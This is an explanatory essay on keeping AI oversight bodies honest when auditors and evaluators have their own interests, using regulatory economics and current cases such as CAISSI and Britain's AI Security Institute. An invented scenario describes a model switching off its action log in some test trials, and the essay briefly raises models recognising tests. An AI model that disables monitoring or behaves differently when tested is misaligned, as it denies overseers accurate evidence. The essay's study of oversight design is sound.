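# Designing AI oversight bodies that stay reliable when overseers pursue their own interests

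## What AI oversight bodies do and what their staff may want

In AI oversight, outsiders check the companies that build AI systems. Overseers test models before release, read safety records, interview staff and, in some fields, decide whether a product may be sold. Outside checks are needed because companies have reasons to play down faults in their own products and the public cannot inspect a large AI model. But overseers have their own interests. They earn fees or salaries and may want another job one day, and the bodies that employ them need budgets and the cooperation of the companies they check. Regulators of banks, medicines and company accounts have long faced this problem. Existing AI oversight bodies are only a few years old, and others have not been created yet.

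Economists describe the arrangement as a chain of three parties. The principal is the public, or the legislature acting for it. The overseer is a person or body that checks developers for the principal. The developer is the AI company being checked. The principal needs an overseer because it cannot see what happens inside the developer. But it cannot see much of what the overseer does either, and it may learn only from an accident years later that a report that found no problems was wrong.

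In practice, the chain of delegation is longer. A legislature hands the work to an agency, the agency relies on its staff, and the staff may rely on a private firm's tests. An organisation and the people in it can also have different goals. For example, the head of an agency may want a bigger budget, while the tester who writes the report may want to finish work on time.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and licensing

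Policy papers tend to group these activities together. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026), for example, treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related practices. They are closely related, but they differ in what the overseer delivers.

An audit is an outside check of a company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard, and it ends in a report. Illinois, for example, will require the largest developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit from 2028, as the law firm Latham & Watkins describes in *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

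An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, and it need not have a pass mark. For example, Britain's AI Security Institute measured how far open models, whose files anyone can download, lagged behind closed models in hacking ability. Two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Certification is a formal statement that a firm, product or process meets a standard. Buyers may rely on it, but nobody needs it to trade. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) proposes that the UK Accreditation Service certify companies as fit to test AI models for uses such as critical national infrastructure.

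A licence is permission that a company needs before it can release a product or carry on a business. Virginia's legislature has told a commission to recommend a scheme for licensing AI auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, and California has passed a law creating a register that auditors must be on to offer AI audits. Developers, by contrast, don't need a licence to release a model under the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

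The kind of output an overseer produces affects how the overseer's interests can do damage. An evaluator who reports findings without a pass mark can soften one by changing an adjective, and few readers will notice. A licensing official has less scope to soften a decision through wording, but a single approval may be worth a great deal of money to the applicant.

### Who checks frontier AI in December 2026

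A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The best-known private evaluators of these models are METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research, a British organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Both get access to unreleased models when a developer agrees to it.

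Government testers also work by agreement with developers. The American testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By May 2026, when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST, the federal standards institute that houses the centre. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. The centre is also industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and research on commercial AI. An office that is supposed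 to maintain good relations with an industry and also find fault with its products may end up doing only one of the two.

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, is a directorate of the science department. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. They also note that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill.

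New state laws will also require auditors. A *Chicago Tribune* column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), complained that the Illinois statute describes a profession that does not exist. California's 2025 law is gentler. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that it relies on developers, who hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. The law also empowers government bodies to verify these disclosures, which still requires people able to do so.

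### The interests that can bend a judgement

An overseer's interests can lead to leniency (reporting milder faults than the evidence supports), severity (reporting worse faults than the evidence supports) or neglect (not looking hard enough to know what faults there are). The table groups common interests by which of these they usually lead to.

| Interest | How it reaches the judgement | Usual direction |
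|---|---|---|
| Client fees | The developer can give next year's contract to another firm | Leniency |
| A future job | Developers are likely next employers, and they pay well | Mostly leniency; severity where toughness advertises skill |
| Agency budget | Whoever sets the budget may reward alarm or may reward quiet | Either leniency or severity |
| Continued access to models | The developer can keep the next model back | Leniency, or silence about a finding |
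| Saving effort | A thin test takes less time and can look the same in print | Neglect |
| Avoiding blame | The public sees the harm from a bad approval and seldom sees the cost of a needless delay | Severity in licensing; neglect where an unasked question leaves no record |
| Political or ideological aims | The overseer, or the overseer's superior, prefers one answer before the test begins | Either leniency or severity |

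Access to models is the interest most specific to AI, because testers cannot do their work without it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration then dropped the request, according to a Telegraph story that The Straits Times relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. Staff at such institutes now know how quickly they can lose access. However, nothing in the episode suggests that the institute softened a finding to regain access, and the request came from a foreign government rather than a developer the institute had offended.

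CAISSI is the clearest current case of an AI tester under budgetary and political pressure. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and no permanent head. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that two former officials said the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters had passed on a report of a plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that the White House will mute findings in deference to the industry, while others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre prominence and money. Both could be right, because a body that expects money from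 a patron has a reason not to embarrass that patron. The same pressure could also make findings harsher, for example if the White House wanted alarming results about a foreign competitor's model. While the reports stay unpublished, outsiders cannot judge whether any finding has in fact changed.

Staff may also think about future jobs, and the contributor list of *Trust but Verify*, a study of how California should check AI developers, illustrates how small this labour market is. Eighteen people wrote or advised on the study. By publication, one writer had moved to Anthropic, another to the California Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence that anyone biased the study, but they do mean that an expert on overseeing developers can reasonably expect a job offer from one.

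Some interests encourage honesty, and defenders of private auditing cite reputation most. Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have every reason to be careful because one fraud can destroy them, as happened to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it signed off the energy company Enron's books. That risk may make auditors more careful, but it did not stop Andersen from signing.

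### One softened finding, four explanations

An evaluator may soften a report for reasons other than corruption. In an invented case, an evaluator tests a model before release and finds that it switched off the log of its actions in 6 of 200 trials. In her draft, she writes that the model "sometimes disables monitoring". After a call with the developer, she changes this to "minor logging irregularities under artificial conditions", and the developer releases the model. A reader of the final report cannot tell why she changed the wording, and at least four explanations are possible.

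An overseer may take a bribe from a developer, with both understanding what the money is for. Bribery is the crudest form of collusion, which is any arrangement, often unspoken, in which an overseer softens a finding in return for a benefit. Economists call the benefit a side payment, but it need not be cash. A hint about next year's contract can serve the same purpose, often without breaking any law. The familiar tools of criminal law apply to outright bribes because investigators can look for a transaction, a witness might talk, and the threat of punishment might deter an overseer who knows the bribe is wrong.

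Perhaps instead nobody offered her anything, and her institute has gradually come to favour the developer. Years ago it adopted the developer's test designs and its view of which conditions count as artificial. Her manager remembers the team losing early access to a model because of a blunt report. Any of her colleagues would have made the same edit. This is capture, in which an overseer's decisions persistently favour the interests of those it oversees. Dismissing her would not fix it, since her replacement would learn the same habits. The remedy has to change the institution, for example by giving it a legal right to see models or funding that does not depend on the industry's goodwill.

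A third possibility is that she sincerely believes the new wording. She has worked with the developer's engineers for months and likes them. She heard their explanation before she had settled on her own, and the evidence was ambiguous enough for it to sound right. The threat of prosecution does little to deter this kind of unconscious bias, because she thinks she is being accurate. Procedural safeguards are more likely to help. Her institute could decide in advance how many failures count as serious, give the raw results to a colleague who has never met the company, and withhold the developer's comments from her until she has committed to a finding.

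Finally, she may not be good enough at the job. She may overlook that six failures in 200 trials, a rate of 3 per cent, would mean 30,000 disabled logs in a million sessions. Or she may be unable to tell whether the model behaved differently because it had recognised the test. Others would share this failing, since the Center for Democracy and Technology calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Training and better measurement would help, but a stricter conflict-of-interest rule would not, because she has no conflict.

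In a young field, an incompetent evaluator can look a lot like a captured one. A long run of reports could in principle separate the unskilled evaluator from those who are bribed, captured or friendly to the developer, because her mistakes should be too harsh about as often as too mild, whereas theirs favor the developer. But an evaluator who lacks the skill to judge for herself will often borrow the developer's explanation, and then her mistakes favor the developer too.

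The wrong remedy can also make things worse. A cooling-off period, which bars people for a time from moving between an overseer and a company it oversees, guards against favours to a future employer. But it also excludes some of the people who understand the models best, so it can worsen the problem if the overseer lacks skill. Training an evaluator who takes bribes will mostly help her justify her decisions more convincingly.

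### What policy experts said about industry influence

The best interview evidence on how AI companies influence their would-be overseers is from early 2024, before any of the audit laws. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 anonymous interviews with experts from government, research and civil society, most of them in the United States. They showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

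Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means steering which problems policymakers think about, and it includes supplying the default standards and measurements. Direct advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Influence over academics came up in ten, and information management, where a company chooses what officials get to know, came up in nine. Only four experts mentioned donations and gifts. So these experts were mostly concerned with influence over what officials hear and take for granted, which is closer to capture and bias than to bribery.

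Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than most commentators on AI do, including lobbying to weaken rules as well as lobbying to tighten them. They count industry influence as capture only if it produces policy that goes against the public interest. They think some industry participation is desirable because companies have expertise that regulators lack. Most of the people they interviewed did not think American AI policy was captured by this definition at the time, though many disliked how much influence the industry had. Most feared that capture would bring weak rules or none. Only three discussed the older worry in economics that established firms welcome heavy regulation because it keeps competitors out.

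These are counts of what interviewees mentioned and do not measure how much any channel changed a decision. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through referrals and prompted interviewees with a list. They approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the industry's own account is missing. The interviewees said relatively little about enforcement, probably because no government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues did list the capture of private regulators as a channel, such as when a company grows so close to its auditors that the audits stop working, but AI had hardly any auditors in early 2024.

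## The economic theory of supervising a self-interested supervisor

Economists who study oversight usually assume that an overseer will soften a finding whenever they benefit from doing so, and then ask which rules would make honesty benefit them more. The assumption is much older than their models. In a 1741 essay, David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to work on the maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", with no aim except private interest. Hume did not believe that most people are knaves, and he found it odd that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained that people behave worse in groups. Someone who would be ashamed to cheat for himself will cheat for his party, because his own side will applaud him.

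George Stigler, a Chicago economist, applied similar reasoning to regulation in 1971. He argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, and he drew on Mancur Olson's work on collective action to explain why. Suppose a rule moves $100m a year from ten million customers to five firms. Each customer loses only $10 and has little reason to object, while each firm gains $20m and will hire lobbyists. In 1976, after a decade in which consumer groups had won some fights, Sam Peltzman broadened the theory so that officials weigh competing interests and do not always favour business. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) describes a rival to Stigler's approach, which treats regulators as benevolent people who lack only information.

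### Do rules for knaves produce knaves?

The economist Bruno Frey objected in 1997 that a constitution written for knaves drives out civic virtue. Samuel Bowles and Julian Le Grand developed the point in later books. An official may do careful work out of pride or duty. If her employer then offers a bonus for each fault she finds, or monitors her as if she were a suspect, she may come to see the work as a bargain and do only what it rewards.

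The best-known evidence comes from Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. Late collections roughly doubled there and did not fall back after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as a price. Günther Schulze and Björn Frank's bribery experiment on students is closer to the problem of overseers. A risk of detection deterred some bribe-taking but also weakened the participants' own motive to be honest.

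The effect is real, but these studies are weak grounds for trusting overseers to police themselves. The Haifa fine was small, and nobody in either study was deciding a question worth millions to a company. In Gujarat, a field experiment that changed pollution auditors' incentives made their reports more truthful. The objection probably matters most for the form that rules take. Repeating a random sample of everyone's tests implies little about any one evaluator's character, whereas offering her a bounty for each fault signals that the agency expects her to be honest only if paid.

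### Tirole's model of hidden payments

Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, published in a journal in 1986) models a chain of principal, supervisor and agent. The agent does the work and chooses how much effort to make. The principal cannot see this effort, but the supervisor sees some evidence of it and reports to the principal.

In Tirole's running example, a worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the parts arrive. A production engineer counts the faulty parts in a sample and reports the number. If the principal can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker, she can solve the problem easily by paying the engineer a fixed salary, so that he gains nothing by lying, and paying the worker according to the engineer's report.

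This arrangement fails if the worker can secretly pay the engineer. The worker loses money for each fault the engineer reports, so both gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and they split what the worker saves. In this example, the principal then can't learn anything from the engineer, however much it pays him, and would do better not to employ him.

That extreme result depends on the principal never finding out whether the parts were good. If she later sees evidence of their quality, such as customer complaints, she can tie the engineer's pay to it, and his reports regain some value. An AI overseer's principal may eventually see records of accidents and misuse, but they arrive late, and a dangerous model may cause no visible accident for years.

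Tirole found most of his evidence that supervisors and the people they supervise form such coalitions in sociology. Michel Crozier had studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly. In both, foremen usually sided with their workers, and managers struggled to learn from them what was happening in the shops. This is decent evidence that supervisors withhold information. It is much weaker evidence that anyone rewards them for it, unless avoiding conflict counts as a reward, as it does in Tirole's theory.

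### Capture as a problem of buying silence

Laffont and Tirole applied the chain to a legislature, an agency and a regulated monopoly, in work published in final form in 1991. In their model, the monopoly's costs are either low or high, and only the monopoly knows which. The agency investigates and finds either proof of the true cost or nothing. It can hide proof but cannot forge it.

If Congress learns that costs are low, it pays the firm only enough to cover them. If the agency says that it found nothing, Congress has to offer terms that a high-cost firm would accept. A low-cost firm accepts the same terms and keeps the difference between the payment and its costs as surplus. It would therefore spend up to the amount of that surplus to keep the agency silent.

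Stigler described regulation as a market in which the group willing to pay the most gets the policy it wants. Laffont and Tirole found that a group's power also depends on whether it wants information hidden. In their model, an overseer can be paid only to withhold information, so a group that wants it disclosed has nothing to pay for. Groups with opposed aims can also both want information withheld, so adding an opposing lobby does not guarantee balance. In one version of the model, residents near a polluting plant want Congress to stay uninformed because it then orders less output, and the firm wants the same because it then keeps its surplus. Giving the residents more influence raises the firm's profit, at least where Congress cannot shut the plant.

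### The condition for honesty

The same reasoning gives a simple test for any overseer who has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to soften the report. A softened report is worth V to the developer. A share k of the developer's spending reaches the overseer as something she values, so the largest side payment she can receive is worth kV to her. If she softens the report, someone exposes her with probability q, and she then loses L. If she reports the fault, she may receive a reward R.

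Reporting the fault earns her a salary plus R. Softening it earns the same salary plus kV, less an average loss of qL. The salary appears on both sides and drops out, so honesty pays at least as well when

**qL + R ≥ kV**

The expected loss from exposure, plus any reward for an adverse finding, must be at least as large as the side payment the company can deliver. Laffont and Tirole's model leaves out exposure, so the bonus for revealing the firm's low cost must be at least the firm's stake divided by 1 + λ, where λ is the extra amount the firm must spend to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. In the notation above, k equals 1/(1 + λ).

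The condition assumes that the overseer is risk-neutral and keeps the side payment even after exposure. If the payment is a promised job, however, exposure often means losing it. The expected payment then falls to (1 − q)kV, and honesty is somewhat easier to secure.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish a bargain over a fault the supervisor has already found from an earlier bargain in which the agent pays her to stop looking. The earlier bargain is probably harder to expose, because an overseer who ran no test has no hidden result for an investigator to find. Angelucci and Russo (2012) conclude that when nobody can verify what the supervisor saw, she is useful only if the principal appoints her before the agent acts. For AI, this result favours appointing an evaluator before training starts rather than after the model is finished.

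### Why side payments lose value on the way

A company that spends a dollar on influencing an official seldom gives the official a dollar's worth of benefit. Laffont and Tirole describe cash bribes as feasible but uncommon. More often the company offers future work, friendship, contributions to politicians who have sway over the agency, or restraint in criticising the agency. Cash exposes both sides to a risk of prosecution. Dinners and conferences are more often legal, but the official values them less than the money spent on them.

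Some of the loss comes from the official's conscience. Laffont and Tirole count an agency's concern for public service among the reasons that favours are an inefficient way to reward it, because an official who dislikes serving a private interest needs a larger favour to compensate. Frey's objection therefore enters the condition through k, since a rule that damages public spirit raises k and with it the temptation. A small fine for leniency could do net harm if it adds less to qL than to kV.

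The size of the loss can also depend on how openly a firm rewards regulators who favor it. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a firm may prefer to offer a well-paid future job over a hidden payment, because the job shows other regulators that the firm keeps its promises. The value of k can also vary. In *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, it depends on the size of the stake, the accuracy of the supervisor's information and the supervisor's dislike of risk, so a reform aimed at one side of the condition may also change the other.

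### Lowering the stake

Laffont and Tirole's main practical conclusion is that the principal (Congress, in their model) should make the overseer's report matter less to the company. The low-cost firm gains when the agency stays silent because Congress offers the high-cost firm a strong incentive to cut costs, and the low-cost firm can collect the same reward with less effort. If Congress weakens that incentive, the high-cost firm does less to cut costs, which is a real loss, but the low-cost firm has less to gain by hiding and less to offer the agency for its silence. The low-cost firm ends up with a smaller surplus than if collusion were impossible.

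Tirole expected organisations to rely on impersonal rules and to give supervisors less discretion than their knowledge would justify, because a supervisor whose opinion has little effect on decisions is not worth bribing.

For AI, a legislature could reduce what a developer stands to lose from an adverse report by letting the report restrict a release instead of blocking it. The developer might have to begin with a small group of customers, or switch off one capability until it fixes the fault. But the threat of a blocked release also gives the developer a reason to build a safer model. A report with no consequences would remove the temptation to collude, but it would do very little to make models safer.

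### A worked example: a report worth $50m

Suppose, using invented figures, that a favourable report is worth $50m to a developer because it allows a release three months earlier. The developer would spend up to that amount on influence, and a tenth of what it spends reaches the evaluator as something she values, so she could gain up to $5m. If she softens the report, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will discover it and she will lose her job, which is worth $3m in future pay. Her expected loss is therefore $0.6m.

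The gap is $4.4m. The developer does not have to come close to its limit. If it spends $6m, it can deliver $0.6m, which matches her expected loss, and it then gains $50m. The table shows how large a change would close the gap if the public changed only one thing.

| What changes | Starting value | Value that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of a favourable report to the developer | $50m | $6m |
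| Share of spending that reaches the evaluator | 10% | 1.2% |
| Evaluator's loss on exposure | $3m | $25m |
| Chance of exposure | 20% | None; certain exposure deters only $3m |
| Reward for an adverse finding | Nothing | $4.4m |

Each of these changes alone is extreme, but moderate ones work together because the terms multiply. Suppose staged release cuts the stake to $20m and limits on later jobs cut the evaluator's share to 5 per cent, so that the temptation falls to $1m. If backchecks (unannounced repeats of part of an audit by a second party) and preserved test logs raise the chance of exposure to 35 per cent, her expected loss rises to $1.05m. She is then slightly better off being honest, even without a bonus or a higher salary.

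The calculation also suggests that private incentives will fail for the most valuable models. If a release were worth $5bn, the same reforms would leave a temptation of $100m, which is more than a career is worth at any plausible salary. Overseers of such models would need a lower stake or a much smaller k.

### High pay and money the overseer can lose

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed two ways to keep enforcers honest. The first is to monitor their performance and pay them enough that they fear losing the job. The second is to let them share in the compensation that offenders pay.

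High pay works only through L, and only when exposure is possible. If nobody ever checks, an official on a very large salary can take the side payment and keep the salary too. The effect of high pay also depends on how much better the job is than her next-best one. A dismissed police officer may struggle to match his old pay, but an evaluator at a government institute could earn more at a developer. She might lose little from dismissal besides her reputation, and a developer that had benefited from her leniency might not mind the damage to it.

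Paying everyone a premium is expensive. Becker and Stigler would recover the cost by charging enforcers an entrance fee, which acts as a bond. An enforcer earns interest on the fee through her salary and gets it back as a pension if she retires with a clean record. The fee costs an honest enforcer nothing over her career, and the risk of losing it deters corruption even in her last year of work, when she has little future pay left to lose.

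The bond required in the $50m example is far too large for an individual. An evaluator with a job worth $3m and a 20 per cent chance of exposure would need to post a further $22m. A large evaluation firm might manage that, but a small non-profit could not, so the requirement could exclude the less conflicted bodies and leave only the wealthy ones.

Governments already use pensions in this way, though not very firmly. Johnsen and Marcus (2020), in *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct*, apply the theory of efficiency wages (pay high enough that workers fear losing it) to American police. New Jersey makes honourable service a condition of a public pension. Yet the New Jersey Office of the State Comptroller's *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that 21 members of the police and firefighters' pension system had evaded timely reviews of their service because of a weakness in the retirement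 process. Even when the pension board had a member's full disciplinary history, some of its decisions looked inconsistent or illogical to the investigators. The q in the honesty condition is therefore the chance that somebody discovers the misconduct and a board then takes the money. Drafters of forfeiture rules tend to concentrate on the size of the penalty, but boards can fail to impose it for years without attracting notice.

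### When rewards invite false accusation

A reward for adverse findings does not depend on anyone catching the overseer, which makes it seem the easiest repair, but it also tempts her to report a fault when there is none. In the example, a $4.4m bonus would remove the evaluator's $4.4m incentive to be lenient, but she could also collect it by describing an ambiguous result as dangerous. If doing so carried the same 20 per cent risk of losing her $3m job, her expected loss would be $0.6m, leaving an expected net gain of $3.8m.

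In general, the reward must be large enough to make up the shortfall for a guilty developer, but no larger than the expected penalty for falsely accusing an innocent one. Both conditions can hold only if the expected penalties for leniency and false accusation add up to at least kV. Rewards therefore reduce the need to catch lenient overseers but increase the need to catch harsh ones, which helps only if false accusations are easier to detect. They may be, since an accused developer has a strong reason to contest the finding, while one that benefited from leniency will keep quiet.

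Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, show how both kinds of corruption weaken deterrence. In their numerical example, the fine for an offence is $10,000 and an enforcer catches 11 per cent of offenders. With honest enforcement, anyone who would gain less than $1,100 from the offence obeys the law. If enforcers instead take a $7,000 bribe in place of the fine, an offender expects to pay $770. But an innocent person also has a 3.3 per cent chance of meeting an enforcer who can frame him, and would pay the same $7,000 to avoid being framed, so he expects to pay $231. Breaking the law therefore adds only $539 to a person's expected payments, less than half of the $1,100 under honest enforcement.

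A large enough reward for reporting offences would end the bribery. It would also make framing innocent people more profitable and raise the amount enforcers charge to leave people alone, because an enforcer who accepts hush money gives up the reward. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best reward may be low or high, depending on which danger is greater. Under their basic assumptions, they also find that the state should not punish extortion, because enforcers who could no longer extort money might frame people instead, which is worse.

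Laffont and Tirole avoid these problems by assuming that an agency cannot forge evidence. That assumption is reasonable for an invoice, but for AI it depends on the kind of finding. If an evaluator saves the prompts, model version and settings, a second team can rerun the test and see whether the failure recurs. A judgement that a model "seems deceptive" can't be checked this way, so a bonus for reaching it would be dangerous.

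Becker and Stigler's plan for private enforcement included a safeguard that made enforcers pay the defendant's legal costs when they lost a case. But payment by results can also weaken enforcement when every accusation is true. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on enforcers whose income depends on detections, builds on the argument that such enforcers may avoid very strict monitoring because strong deterrence reduces their revenue. Similarly, an evaluator who earns money from each fault has no financial reason to want developers to stop making them.

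### When some collusion costs less than preventing it

To close the gap in the example with a reward, the public must pay $4.4m for every adverse finding. Taxes distort the economy, and Laffont and Tirole put the distortion at roughly 30 cents for each dollar raised in the United States, so the reward costs taxpayers $5.72m. If the evaluator's gain counts as part of society's welfare, subtracting her $4.4m leaves a net cost of $1.32m. Under either measure, the public does better to tolerate some softened reports if the average one causes less harm than the reward's cost. The case for tolerance is stronger when most overseers are honest, because the state cannot tell who they are and pays them for findings they would have reported anyway.

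Laffont and Tirole note that Congress may save money by letting a private group's side payments form part of an agency's reward, if the group can deliver benefits to the agency more cheaply than the tax system can. They think this unlikely in rich countries, where collecting taxes is fairly efficient. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png found in 1995 that a government should eliminate bribery, but Polinsky and Shavell point out that this result relied on fines with no upper limit.

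A regulator could accept this reasoning for late paperwork or a badly formatted safety report, but much less easily for a test of whether a model helps people make weapons. One softened finding in such a test might do more harm than decades of rewards would cost.

### Paying the monitor to find planted faults

A fixed salary gives an overseer no reason to lie, but no reason to work either. Tirole set this problem aside by taking the supervisor's effort as given. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010; revised version in the *American Economic Review*, 2012) addresses it with the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to check each night whether the money in the till matches the bills. Only Bob knows whether he counted. If Ann pays him for reporting a particular result, whether a match or a mismatch, he will report that result without counting.

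In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till herself on some nights. She pays Bob on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that the till is correct, so he can be sure of his pay only by counting.

The formal version has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The principal usually tells Friday to work but sometimes secretly tells him to shirk, and pays Robinson for a report that matches the instruction. The table applies Rahman's payments to a principal who tells Friday to shirk in 10 per cent of cases. Checking takes Robinson 1 unit of effort.

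| What the monitor does | Pay if nothing is planted (90%) | Pay if a fault is planted (10%) | Average pay | Average pay minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 1.11 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Does not check; reports "no fault" | 1.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not check; reports "fault" | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The three choices have the same payoff, so any increase in both payments makes checking the best one. If the principal raises both by 10 per cent, checking yields 1.2 units and guessing yields 1.1. The principal can also plant faults less often, but she must then pay more for a correct "fault" report. If she planted faults 1 per cent of the time, the payment would be 100 units. A legal or budgetary cap on payments therefore limits how rare she can make planted faults.

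The scheme also requires the principal to know what she planted, keep it from the monitor, and stick to the promised payments. The monitor must be unable to recognise a planted fault without doing the work. Friday, the worker, must keep the secret too, because if he tells Robinson, the monitor, what the principal asked him to do, neither has to make any effort. Rahman can adjust the payments so that Friday has no wish to volunteer the information, but with only these two people, Robinson can still pay him for it. Adding a third participant can make a collusion-proof version possible.

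The company under examination cannot run the scheme either. If Friday were the principal, he would set the trick questions about his own conduct and would prefer not to pay Robinson's wage. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator is in much the same position.

Bob's contract punishes him for reporting a mismatch on a night when Ann took nothing, which is harmless only if nobody else steals. AI models have many faults that no regulator planted, and an evaluator on Bob's contract would lose money by reporting them. A usable contract would have to pay the evaluator for finding planted faults and have another team check any other faults she reports before deciding whether she was wrong.

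Even so, covert tests of this kind are common. Rahman notes that the American airport security agency superimposes pictures of bombs on baggage scanners' screens, that police departments have left wallets of marked money near patrol officers, and that Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixes in images whose quality is already known. These examples show that organisations can run such tests, but not how much honesty the tests produce. An AI regulator could hide transcripts with known violations among the ones an evaluator reviews. It would be wise to prepare them without the developer's help, since the developer could warn the evaluator.

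### The last guardian

That leaves the question of who checks Ann, which Rahman answers in part with a mathematical argument. If a monitor's departure from her instructions changes what she reports, the principal can design payments that discourage it. If the departure never changes her reports, whatever the worker does, she still detects misconduct as well as she would by following the official procedure, so nobody needs to prevent it. An evaluator who skips a redundant test is an example. But the argument assumes that the principal keeps her promises, and a political principal may want a particular answer. Laffont and Tirole likewise assume a benevolent Congress, which they call an oversimplification.

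Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), addresses the regress more directly. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who joked that a husband could not trust the men he hired to guard his wife. If every guardian needs another, the chain never ends, and Hurwicz notes that the supply of guardians is usually finite. Plato had thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

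Hurwicz's solution is partly moral. Some people, whom he calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. He thought such people were rare but did exist, and gave certain judges as an example. This gives a role to the public spirit that Frey, Bowles and Le Grand want to protect. Not every evaluator has to be honest on principle if a few people in the right posts are, but the system needs a way to find those people and appoint them.

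Self-interest can also be enough to end the chain of supervisors. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage up to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Senior judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted them. The officials were not elected, but they had selfish reasons to prosecute, because the case advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption. The chain can also form a circle, in which one guard watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. Hurwicz assumes here that being watched makes a guard honest, but three guards who can make hidden payments to one another might agree to share the treasure.

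In a democracy, Hurwicz places voters at the top. They can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, which gives the next official a selfish reason to behave better. He did not claim this always works, and cited Prohibition as a law that American society never managed to enforce. Voters also need to know what happened. A voter can punish a minister whose inspectors ignored a collapsed bridge, but she will not learn that an evaluator changed "disables monitoring" to "minor logging irregularities" unless somebody publishes both drafts.

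## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most audited companies choose their own auditor and pay it. This auditee-pays model is used for company accounts, most credit ratings and the certification of many foods and timber products. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the main experiment on the subject. In every market the researchers knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

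A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can reward leniency at unusually low cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer must buy an audit every year and can choose among three firms, each of which charges $2m and makes a profit of $500,000. The firm it hires this year reports two serious faults, so the developer pays the bill in full and hires another firm next year. The strict firm has lost $500,000 a year without anyone offering a bribe, and its rivals can guess why. Influencing an overseer with favours or future jobs usually costs a developer more than the overseer gains, but switching auditors here costs nothing extra because the developer has to buy an audit from someone.

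A lenient auditor also has lower costs. If both sides expect a clean report, the auditor can skip most of the tests and offer a lower price. A company that only wants the cheapest audit may therefore hire a lenient auditor without intending to.

### Car inspections in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test vehicle emissions, and car owners choose where to go. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million computer-based tests that 11,423 garages and other sites carried out from 2007 to 2010. Garages could attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less, because the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

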